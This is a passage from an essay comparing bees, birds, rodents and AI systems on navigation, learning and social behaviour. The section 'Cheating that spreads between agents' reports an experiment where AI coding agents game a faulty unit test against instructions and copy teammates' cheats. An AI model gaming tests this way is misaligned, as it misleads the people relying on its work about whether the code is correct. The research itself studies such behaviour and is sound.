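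Of the machines discussed here, Bee-Nav's method is closest to an animal's, though more in strategy than in circuitry. The drone tracks its heading with gyroscopes and uses an ordinary image-processing network. A rival network modelled on the insect brain has not yet performed as well. Ou and colleagues also point out that Bee-Nav has only one home and no cognitive map.

Their results are relevant to the dispute about bees because they show that an agent without a map can find its way home from places it has never visited. In simulated forests, the system sometimes got home from 25 metres away after learning only the area within 10 metres. However, Menzel's bees flew home over several hundred metres, and nobody has shown that this method works from so far outside the learned area.

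### Unfamiliar buildings

To find an object in a building it has never entered, a robot has to explore, recognise the object, and then steer to it. *Deploying Foundation Models for Embodied Navigation* (2026) gives the example of unpacking a robot in a new home and asking it to find your shoes. Agents trained in simulators often do badly when they first move to the real world, so researchers increasingly use foundation models, which are very large networks trained on internet data.

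The main difficulty is recognising the goal. *StopWatch* (2026) reports the best results so far on six benchmarks of this kind. When its developers gave the system correct information about what was in view and how far away the goal was, it succeeded 89% of the time. Without this information, the system did better when they trained one model to recognise the goal and another to choose movements.

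Robots can do this outside simulators too. In *CSG-Nav* (2026), a robot using only its onboard computer found a water cooler in a small office in all five attempts, but had trouble with a target mounted above its camera's view. In *GG-Nav* (2026), a four-legged robot sent its camera images to a server that ran the model, and the robot could ask a person which of several similar objects was the right one. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five navigation models on two robots in five environments. They warn that success rates alone can be misleading, because a robot can count as successful even if it takes a poor path or collides with things on the way.

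A bee also recognises a flower and steers to it, with under a million neurons and far less training data. But it looks for only a few kinds of things, while these robots can search for almost anything a person can name. The robots need their larger networks and additional training data partly to handle that range.

### Maps in language and vision models

General-purpose models that take in both text and images are much worse at reasoning about space than at describing pictures. On *SpatiaLab* (2026), a set of questions about realistic images, the best model answered 40.9% of the open-ended questions correctly, compared with 64.9% for people.

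In *Lost on Campus*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models move through a realistic three-dimensional reconstruction of a university campus. Each model received a photograph of a place 5 to 25 metres away and had to go there. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, stopped within 5 metres of the goal in 49.6% of 1,500 attempts and within 2.5 metres in 25.7%. It came within 5 metres at some point in 67.7% of attempts, so it often passed the goal without stopping. The models were weakest at predicting what they would see after a movement and at locating themselves on an overhead map. They were all small or inexpensive models, and larger ones might do considerably better.

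In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked larger models to explore simulated rooms and write down their map as they went. GPT-5.2 scored 57% on spatial questions when given a record of someone else's exploration, but only 46% when it explored for itself. Gemini 3 Pro fell less, from 60.5% to 57.3%. A simple program covered the rooms in about 9 steps, while the models took at least 14 and learned no more.

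The maps also got worse as the models kept exploring. When the researchers moved some of the objects, the models often kept the old positions even after seeing the new ones, especially when working from images instead of text. These models therefore have only a weak form of the fourth ability, because they can build a map but have trouble keeping it accurate.

One remedy is to store the map outside the network. In *Active Exploring like a Pigeon*, Deng, Zhang and Qi (2026) gave a model a list of objects with their positions and orientations. The model updated the list with each new view and checked its reasoning with short pieces of Python code. It scored 80.5% on MindCube, a test of spatial reasoning. Pigeons inspired the method, but they use several kinds of map for different distances, and only some of these depend heavily on the hippocampus.

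## Learning

A honeybee learns in several ways. It stops reacting to a leaf that keeps moving harmlessly in the wind, which is habituation. It learns that blue flowers hold nectar, which is associative learning. With training, it can learn to pick whichever of two patterns matches one it has just seen, whatever the patterns are, which is learning an abstract relation. It can start to remember a flower after a single drink, which is one-trial memory. The next day it learns about other flowers without forgetting the way to the hive, which is continual learning. Neural networks can do versions of the first four, but they still have serious trouble with continual learning.

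### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

A rat that repeatedly hears a tone just before it gets food comes to expect food after the tone. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how much it learns each time:

Δ*V* = *α*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

Here *V* is the strength of the association between a cue and the food, and *λ* is the greatest strength that the food can support. Σ*V* is the combined strength of all the cues present, and *α* is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the rat got and what it expected. With *λ* = 1 and *α* = 0.3, the first three trials go like this:

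| Trial | Strength before | Prediction error | Change | Strength after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

The rat learns less on each trial because the food surprises it less. If the food stops coming, *λ* drops to 0, and the association loses 30% of its strength on each trial.

The rule explains blocking, an effect discovered by the psychologist Leon Kamin. Kamin trained rats on one cue until they had learned all they could about it, then presented a second cue together with the first. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, although the outcome always followed it. Suppose ten trials with a light have raised its strength to 0.97. If a tone now accompanies the light, the prediction error is only 0.03, so the tone's strength is only about 0.01 even after many more trials. If a rat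 had the light and tone together from the start, each would reach 0.50. Blocking rules out the theory that animals simply link events that happen close together in time.

The rule does not represent time within a trial, and it cannot explain why animals are slower to learn about a cue they have often encountered without consequence (Dudhabhate and Costa, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 2026).

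### Temporal differences and dopamine

In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to events that unfold over time. In temporal-difference learning, every moment has a value, which is the total reward the agent expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The prediction error is

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)

where *r* is the reward that has just arrived and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The agent then adds *αδ* to *V*(now).

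Suppose a monkey sees a light and, a second later, gets juice worth 1, and let *γ* = 1. The first time, the unexpected juice causes an error of +1, which raises the value of the light. After training, the light has a value of 1 and the juice causes no error. The light is still unpredictable, so the error of +1 now occurs when the light comes on. If the juice doesn't arrive, an error of −1 occurs when it was due. Because the light can now cause an error without any juice, the monkey can also learn to value a tone that comes before the light, which the Rescorla–Wagner rule does not explain.

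In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in macaques follow this pattern. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons they recorded fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, did not change their firing when an expected reward came, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. Steinberg and colleagues later tested whether this signal causes learning. They repeated the blocking procedure in rats but artificially activated the dopamine neurons, and the rats learned about the cue they would otherwise have ignored.

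Programmers have used the same algorithm, temporal-difference learning, to train a program to play backgammon at master level. The algorithm can also arise without anyone programming it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Llama 3 70B simple tasks in which it had to learn from rewards described in its prompt. They found activity inside the model that closely matched temporal-difference errors, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. By altering this activity, they confirmed that the model used it to estimate the value of actions.

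This is the clearest case of a learning procedure shared by animals and AI. Birds may well share it too, since *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex* (Puig, Rose and colleagues, 2014) describes the anatomy of the dopamine system as very similar in birds and mammals. But this case gives premise 2 only limited support, because the dopamine neurons that best fit the theory send their signals to the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, while the shared-algorithm hypothesis is about the pallium.

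The theory also fits dopamine imperfectly. Some dopamine neurons do not signal prediction errors, and dopamine in part of the striatum rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) presents a more basic problem. In the study, thirsty mice learned that a short tone meant sugar water. Mice with a minute between trials took 94 trials on average, while mice with ten minutes took about nine, so both groups needed roughly an hour and a half in total.

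Standard models assume that more pairings in the same time produce more learning, but in this experiment they did not. Burke and colleagues propose that a reward prompts the brain to look back for what came before it, and that an animal learns more from each reward when rewards are rare. Their result also complicates comparisons with machines, because the number of examples a mouse needs can vary tenfold with timing alone.

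### Sameness and difference in bees

*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews a 2001 experiment that tested whether bees can learn the abstract rule of choosing whatever matches a sample. Each bee flew past a sample at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze, then chose between two arms, and got sugar water if it chose the arm that displayed the same thing as the sample. After 60 trials with two colours, bees also chose the match when they saw striped patterns for the first time, and bees trained on patterns did the same with colours. Bees trained on smells also applied the rule to colours. If the bees had learned only that a particular colour meant food, they would have had no reason to prefer one new pattern to another. Other bees learned to choose the option that differed from the sample.

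Sceptics suggested that the bees were just showing their usual tendency to stay with one kind of flower. Giurfa replies that this tendency depends on having found food at the flower, and the sample offered none. He adds that the tendency cannot explain why some bees learned to choose the different option.

*Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) offers a simpler explanation that does account for both rules. When a bee meets the same stimulus again within a few minutes, certain neurons in its mushroom bodies, the brain's centre for associative learning, respond up to 50% less, much as in habituation. In the researchers' model of the bee brain, another group of neurons fires only when that response is strong, which means the stimulus is new. The network only has to learn whether to approach or avoid whatever makes this second group fire.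 Because those neurons respond to newness rather than to a particular colour or pattern, the rule transfers to new stimuli. The model learned about as fast as real bees, which got about 75% of their choices right.

If bees recognise a repeated picture by responding to it more weakly, they can follow an abstract rule without anything like the human idea of sameness. But bees have also learned to match displays by number, choosing two items after seeing two even when the colours, shapes and arrangement changed. Weaker responses would not be enough for this because the picture is not repeated, so some neurons would have to respond to the number itself.

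Another experiment shows why researchers need to watch how bees solve such tasks. Bees can learn to choose patterns in which one shape is above another, which researchers usually count as learning a spatial concept when primates do it. *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task* (Guiraud, Roper and Chittka, 2018) reports that bees inspected the shapes one after another in a regular flight pattern, which turned the problem into a simple discrimination.

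### Pigeons, crows and image networks

According to an analysis that Güntürkün and colleagues cite, pigeons do worse than corvids and parrots at learning rules because they need more trials to learn an association and generalise less to similar features. In other respects, pigeons seem to solve problems as mammals do. For example, both pigeons and monkeys find it harder to distinguish numbers that are close together. This fits the idea that pigeons and crows use similar procedures with different amounts of brain tissue, although different procedures can also produce similar errors.

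Artificial networks used to be far worse than birds at learning to tell whether things are the same or different. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) contrasts newborn ducklings, which learned this from a single example, with the best image-recognition networks of the time, which could not apply it to new objects even after hundreds of thousands of examples.

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, showed that the training method was largely to blame. Ordinary training looks for one set of connection strengths that does well on all the tasks together. They used meta-learning, which looks for a starting point *θ* from which a network can quickly learn any one of the tasks. It minimises

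Σ *L*ₜ(*θ* − *α*∇*L*ₜ(*θ*))

where *L*ₜ is the error on task *t*, and the expression in the outer brackets is the network after one step of practice on that task. Each task used a different type of shape. With ordinary training, the networks were mostly at chance. With meta-learning on the same images, a network with six convolutional layers got about 95% or more right on most types of shape that it had never trained on. It still had more help than the bees, because meta-learning let it practise on a few labelled examples in each episode, while the bees got no reward during the transfer tests.

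### Unlimited associative learning

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed a threshold between limited associative learning and a kind with practically endless possibilities, which they call unlimited associative learning. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five features:

- the cue can be a combination, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell;
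- the cue can be new to the animal, with no reflex or past reward attached to it;
- a cue that the animal has learned can teach it about another cue or action, and so on in a chain;
- the animal can link a cue to an outcome that comes after a gap;
- the animal can quickly change the value it gives to a cue or action.

They conjecture that most vertebrates have all five features, as do octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. Sea slugs and roundworms probably do not. The evidence is incomplete because researchers have tested the features separately, and as of 2020 no one had directly tested all five together in a single species.

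Ginsburg and Jablonka, whose main interest is consciousness, argue that this kind of learning requires so many abilities associated with consciousness that any animal that evolved it is probably conscious. They had good reason to choose a demanding kind of learning, because people can learn a surprising amount from things they do not consciously perceive, as Birch notes in a review of their book, *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*. The argument does not extend to machines. Birch and colleagues accept that an AI system might learn this way without being conscious, because conscious designers could have built it to do so.

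The threshold also matters for premise 1, because generality is the breadth of situations an agent can learn to handle. If unlimited associative learning were enough for general intelligence, and Ginsburg and Jablonka are right about which animals have it, then fruit flies and most vertebrates would be generally intelligent. I think that standard is too weak, because an animal could learn to value any smell and still have only a few ways to respond to it. Unlimited associative learning is more plausible as a requirement for general intelligence than as a definition of it.

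AI agents can have the first four features. The fifth is harder for an agent that only stores a value for each action. Suppose a rat presses a lever for food pellets, and later, away from the lever, the pellets make it ill. When the rat returns to the lever, it presses less. An agent with only stored values would keep pressing until it experienced a bad result from pressing. To act like the rat, it would need a world model to predict that the lever produces pellets.

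### How much experience learning takes

Developers train the largest language models on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person who heard or read 50,000 words a day for 80 years would take in about 1.5 billion words, thousands of times fewer. But animals learn mostly from what they see, smell and do, so it is fairer to compare an animal and a machine on the same task.

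*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. The mice had to cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blasted them with air if it caught them. The agents faced a simulation of the same arena. The mice succeeded 86% of the time and the agents about 80%. However, the mice began avoiding the robot after one blast, while the agents typically needed several. The mice also waited near the entrance and kept to the walls, while the agents headed straight for the goal.

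This difference in caution may have more to do with rewards than with learning. The researchers had set the penalty for a blast equal to the reward for reaching the goal, so taking risks was often sensible. When they made bad experiences count 200 times as much in training and also penalised uncertainty, the overlap between the places that agents and mice visited rose from 21% to 86%.

In one comparison, vision transformers, which are image networks with a design like that of language models, recognised an object from new angles as well as chicks did, or better. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) used data from chicks that spent their first week with a single virtual object, seen from a limited range of angles, and could then recognise it from new ones. The researchers simulated what a chick would have seen and trained the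 networks on 80,000 of the resulting images. At ten images a second, that is a little over two hours of experience, though the networks went through it 100 times.

However, to turn what the networks had learned into answers, the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled images of two objects from 11 ranges of angles. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one of the objects. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn useful visual features from a chick's experience, but weaker evidence that it can do the whole task with no more experience than a chick has.

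Bees also learn simple patterns from few examples. In *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task*, bumblebees could tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign better than chance after 20 to 30 choices, and after 70 they were right at least 92% of the time. A network can learn from as few examples as an animal if its designers build in the right structure. Cope and colleagues' network, whose wiring was copied from the bee, matched honeybees on the sameness task.

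### Whether evolution counts as training

Evolution built that structure into the bee, so counting only the bee's own experiences leaves out much of what prepared it to learn. Han and colleagues make the same point about their mice, which inherited a fear of danger that evolved over millions of years, while the agents started from nothing. On this view, comparing a language model's long training with a single animal's lifetime is unfair, because the training corresponds to evolution as well.

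In meta-learning, an outer loop finds a good starting point, as evolution does, and an inner loop learns a particular task from there, as an animal does during its life. The starting point can greatly affect how much a network learns. Gupta and colleagues' meta-trained networks learned to recognize sameness from the same images from which ordinary networks had learned almost nothing.

Evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. A mouse's genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the connection strengths of Llama 3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes. Genes can specify rewards, learning rules and a plan for the brain's wiring, but not millions of separate facts. A language model's training therefore corresponds partly to evolution and partly to learning within a lifetime, and no one knows how to divide it between the two.

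A better test is how quickly an agent that has finished its training learns something that neither its training nor its ancestry prepared it for. Language models can do this well when the new information is in the prompt. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, made up facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" and questioned a small model about them. When the prompt stated the fact once, 91% of the model's answers reflected it, compared with 4% without it. But the model's connection strengths, or weights, did not change, so the fact would be unavailable in the next conversation unless someone supplied it again.

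### Learning without forgetting

To learn something permanently, a model has to change its weights, and this often damages what it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update their models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation.

O'Neill and colleagues taught their model 20 invented facts, one after another, and then tested it on the first 19. When each lesson repeated the fact in the same two formats, the model answered only 1% of the questions correctly. When each lesson used 24 varied examples, it answered 46% correctly. Retention depended on how the later lessons were taught. As long as those were varied, the model remembered a fact about equally well whether the fact's own lesson had been repetitive or varied.

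In the repetitive condition, the model retained some trace even of facts about which it now failed every question. It still assigned the statement of such a fact a higher probability than it had before training, typically keeping 69% of the original increase. These results come from models with four and eight billion weights, and much larger models may forget less.

A language model can forget some of what it learned because new training text leaves out some tokens. The model has a set of numbers for each token it can produce. When the new text never uses a token, every training step makes the model slightly less likely to produce it, and a common training method enlarges these small changes. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that forgetting was concentrated in these per-token numbers. Changing one setting for that part of the network removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight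 set-ups, without making the models worse at learning the new material. The eighth set-up was unstable.

An agent also has to replace outdated facts without losing the rest of what it has learned. If a country elects a new president, for example, only that fact should change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same model, found none that did well at everything, and concluded that continual learning is "not a single capability". One method, which rewrites the model's instructions but not its weights, quickly improved the model's answers about finance by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when the model moved on to biology. Methods that train a model partly on its own earlier outputs kept old skills better but were slow to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was best at updating facts, but unreliable rewards easily disrupted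 it.

Some systems learn during use. *CLaaS* (2026) describes one that updates a language model's weights from feedback on its work and replays earlier experiences to limit forgetting. But developers may keep a released model's weights frozen even if researchers solve the problem of forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights. If the model goes on learning, they no longer apply to the version people are using.

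## Social behaviour

Social life draws on at least four capacities. One is coordination by largely fixed signals, as when a honeybee that has found food dances in the hive to give other bees the food's direction and distance. Another is social learning, in which animals acquire behaviour by observing or interacting with others. An animal may also recognise individuals, telling one nestmate or rival from another, and it may reason about what others see or know, which psychologists call theory of mind.

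These capacities do not increase together with brain size. According to *Observational Conditioning in Flower Choice Copying by Bumblebees (Bombus terrestris)*, honeybees and stingless bees seem to be the only pollinators that can give nestmates the precise location of food. Bumblebees, whose brains are about as large, can only alert each other that food is available. Nobody has found a comparable code for communicating location in rats or parrots. Paper wasps of the species *Polistes fuscatus* recognise each other's faces, while a close relative, *Polistes metricus*, normally does not. The evidence on social learning and theory of mind is just as uneven.

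### Bumblebees and a two-step box

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle box with sugar water under a transparent lid. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab to turn the lid.

Three bumblebee colonies had access to closed boxes, with no trained bee to show them what to do. Two colonies had access for 36 hours over 12 days, and the third for 72 hours over 24 days. No bee opened a box, and a bee pushed a blue tab fully aside only once. Bumblebees forage for about eight days on average, so most would never have that long to work on the problem.

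Even training the demonstrators was hard, because the bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put sugar water under it. The researchers later removed this reward gradually. Each trained demonstrator then foraged alongside an inexperienced observer for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes. Five of the 15 observers later opened a box alone in a test without sugar, although they had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab.

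Bumblebees can solve easier boxes by themselves. *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) reports that 13 bees in two colonies without a demonstrator learned to open a box that took one push. In another experiment, great tits, whose brains are far larger, did not learn a whole two-step sequence from a demonstrator. They picked up the steps separately and combined them on their own. The two-step tasks given to bees and tits differed, so the results don't show that bees are better at social learning, but they do count against a simple link between social learning and brain size.

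The bees may have learned simply by associating a movement with sugar, without imitating the other bee or understanding what they were doing. All five observers that learned the task had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five observers whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned it. An observer often followed its demonstrator so closely that it made the same movement itself just before the sugar appeared.

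The experiment also used only 15 pairs, so the one-third success rate is a rough estimate. Bridges and colleagues cannot rule out that one bee in a million would solve the box alone, and they did not test whether the skill would spread through a colony and persist. I also suspect that demonstrators helped partly by keeping the observers interested. The control bees gradually stopped trying the closed boxes, while the observers kept seeing boxes open, and the experimenter opened one for them at the end of each session. A useful control would be to give lone bees boxes that occasionally open by themselves.

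### Cockatoos and household bins

Sulphur-crested cockatoos around Sydney open household bins by prising up the lid, holding it and walking along the rim until it falls back. Klump, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation and geographic spread of a complex foraging culture*, asked residents in 2018 and 2019 whether they had seen this, and received 1,396 replies from 478 suburbs. Residents had seen it in three suburbs before 2018 and in 44 by late 2019.

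If cockatoos learn to open bins from each other, new cases should appear near old ones, rather than wherever there are cockatoos and bins, as would happen if each bird worked it out alone. Using a statistical model that accounted for how many people answered the survey in each suburb, the researchers attributed the behaviour to social learning in about 94% of the suburbs where it occurred. They also detected a second, separate invention in the far north of the city.

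Klump and colleagues filmed cockatoos successfully opening bins 160 times and found that the further apart two openings were, the more the birds' movements differed, even after the researchers controlled for differences between individuals. At one site they could identify 114 birds, of which nine opened bins and 27 tried and failed. Most of the successful birds were male, and high-ranking males were more likely to try and to succeed. Cockatoos often drove each other off the bins, so low-ranking birds may have had little chance to practise.

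A later experiment gives stronger evidence of social learning, since something else that neighbouring suburbs have in common could explain the earlier pattern. In *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food*, researchers trained four cockatoos to eat coloured almonds in their shells. Within ten days, 349 birds from five roosts were eating them, and the habit spread along the birds' social ties. Young birds, but not adults, preferred whichever colour was most popular. *Emergence of a novel drinking innovation in an urban population* describes another local tradition, in which cockatoos in western Sydney twist the handles of public fountains to drink, succeeding in 41% of attempts.

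The cockatoos' traditions cover whole districts and last for years, and nobody has shown traditions like these in wild bumblebees. But cockatoos invented bin-opening a second time, which suggests that a cockatoo can discover it alone, whereas no bee discovered by itself how to open the two-step box.

### What a rival can see

Western scrub jays hide food and steal from each other. In a 2001 experiment by Emery and Clayton, described in their paper *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* (2016), jays hid food either in private or while another jay watched. Three hours later, when they were alone, the jays moved the food the other bird had seen them hide and left the rest. Only jays that had stolen food themselves did this. Emery and Clayton suggested that these birds used their own experience of stealing to predict what the watcher would do.

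A much simpler mechanism can produce the same pattern. Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, simulated a "virtual bird" that did not remember whether anyone had watched it. An onlooker caused it stress, and stress made it move its food around more. Moving the food muddled its memory, so it later searched empty places. Each failed search caused more stress, so the bird moved still more food.

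Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested on eight jays whether stress explains why the birds move food they have hidden. Each bird hid some peanut halves in private and others in front of a watcher, all in one tray, and later moved more of those the watcher had seen. Stress from failed searches should have affected both batches. In a second experiment, jays that found their food stolen did not hide more food than usual. These results are hard to reconcile with the stress model, but the jays could still be following a learned rule such as "move food if another bird was watching". *After 150 years of watching* attributes the learned-rule explanation to Penn and Povinelli.

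Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tried to rule out the explanation that ravens only follow rules about another bird's gaze by removing the other bird. Ravens hid food in a room next to one that held rivals. They hid food faster and returned less often to improve their hiding places when the windows between the rooms were open than when the windows were covered and they could only hear the rivals. The ravens then learned to look through a peephole in a cover to see where a person was hiding food. In the test, the windows were covered, one peephole was open, and a loudspeaker in the empty room next door played raven sounds. The nine ravens that had passed the training behaved much as they did when a rival could see them, although they had never seen another raven use the peephole.

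Emery and Clayton consider the experiment an important advance but raise several doubts. Speed and repeat visits are not typical ways of protecting food, and more obvious ones did not differ between conditions. The ravens might also have seen through the peephole that the next room was empty, or become cautious because of strange sounds. Bugnyar and colleagues had already argued that general caution should have made the ravens hide less food, which it did not. But they never played the recording with both peepholes closed, which would have been the most direct check.

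The ravens also did not take advantage of the peephole's limited view. On average they hid 2.8 items out of view of the peephole and 1.8 in view, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have known that an open peephole meant they could be seen, but not worked out which places were visible through it.

The evidence from Eurasian jays is weaker. Earlier experiments had found that these jays hid more food behind an opaque barrier when another jay was present, and preferred to hide the food that the other jay had just eaten its fill of. Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, found neither effect in five experiments in the same laboratory with many of the same birds. Most of their tests used only seven birds, so they could have missed a small effect, and the birds were about five years older than in the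 earlier experiments. Still, the original effects were probably smaller than reported, if they existed. The best evidence for theory of mind in birds therefore comes from a few experiments on small groups, and the raven experiment needs repeating.

### Language models and false beliefs

The standard test of theory of mind in children is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look for the marble, a child who understands that Sally's belief is out of date will say the basket. Bugnyar and colleagues write that most researchers in their field see little evidence that any nonhuman animal can attribute false beliefs.

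Language models handle many written versions of the false-belief task. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written problems as six-year-olds do. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was almost perfect on another version and did not show a bias common in human adults, who tend to overestimate the chance that someone else will look for an object where they themselves know it to be.

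Stories like Sally's are common in the text that models learn from, so a model might succeed by recognising the pattern. The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly about a character who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but wrongly gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time on stories that Sclar and colleagues designed to be difficult. These are old models, and adults sometimes fail altered versions too, but success on the standard story is still weak evidence of a general ability.

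Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model with public weights, to see how they solve the task. They gave the model pairs of stories, such as one in which Alice sees an object move and one in which she looks away. Then they copied the output of one attention head at a time from one story to the other. Attention heads are components that move information between parts of a text. One group of heads registered whether Alice's belief still matched the world, and a later group retrieved the corresponding answer.

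The model used largely the same attention heads when the researchers replaced Alice's belief with a photograph taken before the object moved. It also used them for computer code in which a copy of a list keeps its old values after the original changes. A signal extracted from the photograph problems changed the model's answers about beliefs at least as strongly as one extracted from the belief problems.

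The code contained no story, so the model probably does not rely only on remembered stories about people like Sally. But it seems to treat a false belief much like an outdated photograph. In people, a brain area called the right temporoparietal junction responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model has further machinery specifically for beliefs. Perhaps the false-belief task requires less understanding of minds than psychologists thought.

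Models are less able to rely on remembered stories when they play games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played against programs that adapted to their choices. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in this game, and did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors with increasingly sophisticated opponents. GPT-4.1 matched people in the first game only when prompted to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. People and models alike could do well in either game by finding patterns in the opponent's moves, without thinking about a mind.

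Language models pass tests that no bird has passed, but they get more help. A written story states who was in the room and what they saw, while a raven has to notice a peephole and a sound and work out for itself that they matter.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run language models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks and often work in teams. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) tested whether one agent's behaviour spreads to others. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and an honest agent could report the faulty test instead.

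When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in this record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated.

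Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Agents built on language models therefore do not inevitably learn to cheat from each other.

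Cheating spread among the agents much as bin-opening spread among cockatoos, but the agents did not learn the way cockatoos or bees do. A bee that had learned to open the box could do it later with no demonstrator present. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so any effect depended on the text in their context. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

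Some agents also discovered how to cheat without a teammate, and 30 of 68 did so after reading only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The record seems to have changed the agents' willingness to cheat at least as much as their ability to do so, whereas the bees learned a skill that none had shown before.

The teammate may not have mattered much. When a cheat was presented in the record as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when the same cheat was presented as a teammate's. Much of the effect may come from information about what gets accepted, regardless of who supplies it. Young cockatoos that prefer the most popular almond are perhaps a closer parallel than the bees, but they choose among real foods and benefit from the choice.

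### Motives

A jay that hides food from a rival has a reason to care what the rival sees, because it may go hungry if the rival takes the food. Cockatoos fight over bins, and rank affects which of them eat. Male Eurasian jays share food with their mates, and some experiments suggest that they choose the kind the female currently wants. An agent could be excellent at the reasoning needed to predict what she wants without having any motive to feed her.

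An AI system may match an animal's social reasoning without having any of the attachment, rivalry or care that drive the animal's social life. A model can learn to predict that a person will be sad after a funeral because this helps it predict text, but nothing in that task rewards it for making the person less sad.

Byrnes expects social motives to need their own innate machinery in the part of the brain he calls the Steering Subsystem. If the cortex learns from scratch, it can learn to recognise that a friend is upset, but something else has to make the friend's distress unpleasant. Genes cannot attach a reward to the idea of a friend, because they cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent it. Byrnes thinks circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem solve this problem, starting from cues they can detect without learning, but that researchers do not yet know how the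 circuits do this. On his view, enlarging the learning part of a system would improve its understanding of other people but would not make it care about them.

His argument applies most directly to machines that learn from rewards as he thinks brains do. Language models first learn to imitate text written by people who had these motives, and developers then train them to behave in particular ways. The difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and the models that copied cheats may come partly from such training. If so, developers can instil a fairly stable social disposition without copying a hypothalamus. Attachment is a harder case because it is a lasting tie to a particular individual. A model can write affectionately to anyone, but it will not recognise the same person the next day unless someone stores a record of the conversation.

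## Whether capacities can be put in one order

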